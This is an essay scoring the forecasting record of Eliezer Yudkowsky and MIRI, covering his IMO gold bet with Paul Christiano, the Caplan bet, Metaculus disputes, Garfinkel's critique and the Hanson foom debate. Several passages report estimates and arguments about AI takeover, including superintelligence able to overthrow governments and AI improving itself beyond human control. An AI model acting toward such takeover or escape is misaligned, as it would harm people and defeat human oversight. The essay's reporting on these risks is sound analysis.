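Before the contest, a Manifold user asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on edge cases. Yudkowsky answered on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that it had been "a fairly noticeable debate" and that he expected he and Christiano would work out how it had settled from their own points of view. He hoped they would write this up in enough detail for the market to use.

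After OpenAI's announcement, one reader of Christiano's 2022 post thought the result did not count yet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it already met Yudkowsky's test of technical capability. A later comment reported that the market had resolved YES, "with Paul confirming". This account of Christiano's concession is second-hand, but it is consistent with his published criteria, and his confirmation alone was enough under the market's rules.

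Some archived copies of the market show a different outcome, "N/A", dated 9 December. This almost certainly refers to a separate sweepstakes version, which Manifold had closed because the criteria were not precise enough for that kind of market. The label was already there in January 2025, when people were still trading in the play-money version, so it cannot be based on the result of the July contest.

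Mowshowitz did not find the outcome "super clear cut", because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem and no AI had solved it. However, Christiano had made separate forecasts. He gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold, which happened, and a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which neither company's AI did. He had also said in 2021 that an AI good enough for gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems.

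### Mathematics since 2025

Mowshowitz's post also quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked whether the gold medals meant that AI was clearly on the horizon of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "Obviously not," Litt answered, though he thought AI would probably overcome many or all of the obstacles to high-quality research during his career. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, written in the language Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as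 correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

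## What the bets show about the forecasting record of Yudkowsky and MIRI

### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold, and Christiano gave 8%. When an AI won, Yudkowsky gained log₂(16/8), or one bit, of credit over Christiano. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. On the simplest reading, someone who used to trust the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano.

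Christiano originally made this claim in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and a commenter called it far too strong. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by only about 1.05 after an IMO gold, largely because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He wrote that the forecasts compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right.

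The question was also unlikely to provide much evidence. If 16% were the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose an eighth of a bit the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. It would take about 130 questions like this to favour him by 100 to 1, compared with 32 of the questions about rain. The two men had only one question, and he got the rare large gain on it. If his forecast was 16%, he also thought gold was unlikely.

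Yudkowsky could have gained more credit by committing to a higher probability. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two and urged him to publish a higher number beforehand. At 40%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2.3 bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.6 bits if none did. Readers can't fairly give him that gain for having said "at least", because he never risked the larger loss. He gave no number for the hardest problem, so Christiano gets no credit for his 4% forecast there, even though no AI solved it.

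### What Christiano said he would change

Christiano also wrote in 2022 that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both changes roughly double the odds, so he thought an early gold was about twice as likely in a world heading for either outcome as in one that was not.

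He made the second change because a gold would suggest that progress depends more on who decides to make an engineering effort than on "a slow march of smooth ML [machine learning] scaling". An ability that depends on someone deciding to build it can appear suddenly. He also said a gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, since it would mean his own error bars were too narrow.

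A 2023 comment, evidently by Christiano, on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* helps explain the first change. The writer guessed that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems, and that the research needed to transform the economy falls somewhere in between. He thought 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equally useful improvements in algorithms, would probably close that gap if developers also gathered the right training data. If an AI had won gold in 2023, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030.

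Christiano had said he would change his mind in the same direction but by less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so 40% and 50% are better read as upper limits on how far the result should have moved his views.

He also listed what the forecasts would not test, which included most of what he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about. The forecasts would provide little evidence on deep facts about intelligence, because both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. They would not test trend extrapolation, because there was no trend to extrapolate. Nor would they show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether investors pour money into valuable fields before a takeoff, because theorem proving was neither crowded nor especially valuable.

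Yudkowsky stressed in the comments that he and Christiano had turned to the Olympiad only after he named several events that seemed likelier in Christiano's world than in his own, including somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the $10 trillion model before people had already faced the alignment problem, but he was happy to bet on fast growth. He doubted that any such bet would be decisive, since worldviews mostly get "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

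The way the golds arrived arguably fits Christiano's picture of a crowded field slightly better, because no developer was far ahead. After DeepMind's silver in 2024, two companies announced golds within days of each other. Epoch AI notes that a third, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs. But this is an interpretation made after the event, and neither man had staked a forecast on it.

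### How surprising was the gold?

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. That is about what one would expect to see when an event given an 8% chance is close to happening. He admitted that wanting to stay consistent with his first, much lower numbers had probably pulled his final forecast down, though he thought the speed of progress mattered more.

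Epoch AI argued that little could be learned from the contest, partly because of difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that AI solved. He gave the sixth a 50, a rating he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. Google had already announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Epoch AI concluded that the main advance was in reliability, because the models had to submit a single proof for each problem and left no logical gaps in five of them.

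This is a good argument about what an informed person learned in July 2025. It counts less against Yudkowsky's bit, because the two men made their forecasts when the best systems were far below this level. Most of the surprise came from results that observers had seen before the contest. The problem set was easy, so luck did help him, as it would have helped anyone who forecast a gold.

Christiano's views have since changed far more than he said a gold would change them. In November 2026, after joining OpenAI's board, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He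 sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

None of these is an update of the two numbers from 2022, because they cover different events and two of them assume that nobody slows down. They also came after another 16 months of rapid progress, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change the Olympiad caused. Still, they suggest that his 25% for transformative AI by 2040 was too low by his own later standards.

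### Other forecasters

Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's, but it was not especially high compared with other people's. A commenter on Christiano's post put the chance of a gold at 30%. Another reported pushing the new Manifold market down from 58% to 40%, still two and a half times Yudkowsky's 16%. A 40% forecast would have scored 1.3 bits better than his. The early market was thin and behaved oddly, so its price is only modest evidence, but one reader thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%.

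Metaculus users were slower to expect an AI gold. JGalt, who posts about forecasts on Twitter, listed their median date as 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Most of that change came within a year of Yudkowsky giving a probability twice theirs. He was right that their forecast was too low, and this is probably the best evidence from the Olympiad in favor of his judgment.

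Even people close to the work misjudged how quickly AI would improve at math. OpenAI's Alexander Wei recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems easier than those at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by July 2025. He had thought everyone else was too optimistic. Manifold traders put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at about 85% early in 2025, but at 45% a few days before the contest.

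Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Almost anyone more bullish than the crowd would therefore have looked good over this period. Yudkowsky was in 2021, but we can't tell from a single forecast whether he had insight into AI or a general habit of expecting dramatic events.

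### Scoring the bet with Caplan

The 2017 bet can't be scored because Yudkowsky stated no probability. If the world survives until 2030, Caplan would gain log₂(1/0.65), or about 0.6 bits, on Yudkowsky, assuming Yudkowsky meant 35%, the break-even probability at a real interest rate of 2%, and Caplan meant practically zero. If Yudkowsky meant 10%, Caplan would gain only 0.15 bits.

Human extinction would count far more in Yudkowsky's favor, by about 18 bits if Caplan had put its probability at one in a million, but nobody would be alive to score the bet. Anyone who checks the result in 2030 will therefore find that it counts slightly against Yudkowsky, whatever the true risk was.

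His main claim is that AI much more capable than people will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. Survival would not refute that claim either, because it has no date. The claim would become much less plausible if people built such an AI without solving alignment and went on living alongside it. His $10 bet from 2008, on whether the world would survive a nonaligned superintelligence, comes closer to testing this.

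### What counts as a track record?

A track record, in the strict sense, is a set of forecasts that other people can score. In May 2022 a Metaculus user called Jotto999 set out four requirements in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The forecasts must be recorded beforehand, clear enough that people agree on whether the event happened, stated as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. In the loose sense, a track record is everything a person has predicted, and readers have to decide for themselves what each prediction meant and whether it came true.

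Jotto999 was responding to Yudkowsky's mockery of Metaculus. In April and May 2022, the site's predicted date for a weak form of AGI moved up by years, and Yudkowsky wrote of watching others update "in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken long before. He had given no forecast that anyone could compare with theirs. Jotto999 likened him to a pundit who constantly warns of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls.

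Yudkowsky replied under Jotto999's post that he had made a successful prediction, "if something of a meta one". In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, implying that it would move again, and it did within a month. Eli Tyre, a commenter, answered that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. Another user, artifex, added that a five-year shift at some point in three years was almost certain anyway. The median forecast for general AI later moved from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, then back to 2038.

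Tyre and artifex have the stronger argument in this exchange. A forecaster deserves credit for a prediction only if it could have turned out wrong, and deserves more if other people expected it to.

Yudkowsky's record of explicit bets and forecasts is very short. It includes the Olympiad forecast, two bets he lost in 2016, and two more losses that a commenter found in a public registry of bets. The commenter found no wins there. Yudkowsky had staked 1 against 20 in one of the registry bets, so losing it is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Christiano has also counted against him a failed prediction that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson. Supporters cited some informal successes. Yudkowsky bought stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year, and one commenter remembered him saying in 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress.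 Nobody knows how many similar remarks turned out wrong and were forgotten.

Yudkowsky has given reasons for not building a longer forecasting record. He thinks naming particular years harms clear thinking, fears that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and worries about how AI timelines affect people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that stated probabilities improve with practice, and that someone who never tests his intuitions cannot know how good they are.

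Some defenders thought Jotto999 was asking for the wrong evidence. Elizabeth van Nostrand pointed out that a person can correctly see that a stock is overpriced without knowing when it will fall. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said Yudkowsky had only said that one Metaculus estimate was wrong, without claiming to forecast better in general. Christiano disagreed, because Yudkowsky had said many times that he predicted things better than others and had used that claim to dismiss their arguments.

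Christiano's complaint seems fair. Yudkowsky can reasonably decline to forecast benchmarks and ask people to judge his arguments, but he can't then also ask them to trust his arguments because he forecasts well. But the lack of a strict record is not evidence that he forecasts badly, and Jotto999 expected he would forecast well if he tried.

### His early predictions

A month after Jotto999's post, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which collected examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than they defer to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

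His clearest example is nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He was tentative about the date, but he called deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty" and thought civilization would keep changing until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out. That same year he also predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, but neither the technology nor the war arrived.

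The other clear miss dates from 2001. Yudkowsky's team estimated that its own AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel left out the next sentence, in which the team said this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. The estimate was therefore less overconfident than it looks in his list, but the 15-year range was still wrong.

Garfinkel's remaining examples are arguments he considered weak, including Yudkowsky's case for a very sudden takeoff. Critics objected that Yudkowsky and other researchers still believed these arguments, so they could hardly count as failed predictions. They also objected that the two clear misses were old. Yudkowsky's website told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and in a 2021 essay he described his younger self as "plainly and simply wrong".

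Garfinkel had said from the start that he cherry-picked the examples. He later wrote that he should have explained how he chose them, and that he had not properly defended his conclusion about deference. He was also willing to drop an example about the mathematics of rational choice. But he stood by the charge of overconfidence. He argued that few people in their early twenties help found an organization because they expect a new technology to kill everyone soon, and that this prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today.

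The best reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He also thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but he called a mixed record "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, because thinkers with no embarrassing predictions have often made no bold claims. Ngo would shrink Yudkowsky's probabilities and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that being unusually original is different from having reliable probabilities. Ngo's advice seems right for someone deciding whether to worry about AI at all. But if the choice is between AI risk and pandemics, it matters a great deal whether the chance of doom is 5% or 99%. Yudkowsky's early misses are a reason not to take his number at face value.

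### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky has claimed that his position in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about sudden takeoff has held up better than Hanson's. He had described a small team in a basement, with one or two deep insights and little computing power, writing an AI that can reprogram itself and soon leaves the rest of the world behind. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output might grow by 20 orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

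Christiano gave a mixed verdict in the comments on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky clearly won on how far AI was likely to get, since Hanson had suggested a timeline of about 300 years using a method Christiano considered crazy. He also thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether general methods would beat engineering tailored to each task. Language models have plainly falsified another of Hanson's predictions, which the commenter Zack Davis recalled: that AIs would be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing.

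But Christiano thought Yudkowsky did badly on the debate's central question, whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. By 2022, AI projects already cost billions of dollars, and their results depended mostly on scale and engineering. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that only about 30 people had worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2, and that small teams often beat large ones in software. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on the contributor list for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he was now less confident in it.

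Overall, Christiano judged Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 disagreements better than Hanson's. Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than he had argued, though he takes this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than he said. Progress was also less sudden than he had argued, because years of useful, expensive and imperfect systems came first. His prediction that AI will improve itself far beyond human control remains untested, and Christiano now takes a version of it seriously enough to want companies to pause work on better algorithms.

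### MIRI's share of the record

The Olympiad forecast and the bet with Caplan were Yudkowsky's own, and the bit he won counts toward his record, not MIRI's. MIRI shares some of the early misses, from when it was called the Singularity Institute. According to Garfinkel, it was founded in large part out of fear of nanotechnology, and its original plan was to build a safe superintelligence first. The 2001 timetable was for the institute's own project, as was Flare, a programming language that, according to its documentation, would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel knew of no major use that AI developers had found for the technical work of this period.

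MIRI later dropped the plan to build AGI itself, but it has continued to promote Yudkowsky's arguments. It published the 2008 debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Its September 2024 newsletter linked to Christiano's post about the Olympiad forecasts, less than two months after DeepMind's silver-level result.

Bensinger said in 2022 that he did not expect much from a larger set of forecasts by himself or Yudkowsky. He thought a hundred predictions about AI benchmarks from each influential person in the field would provide perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. He and Yudkowsky were "pretty sure" that they did not know how to predict such advances. Bensinger said they disagreed with their critics about whether progress in AI is predictable at all, so they would change their minds if somebody else predicted it very well for several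 years.
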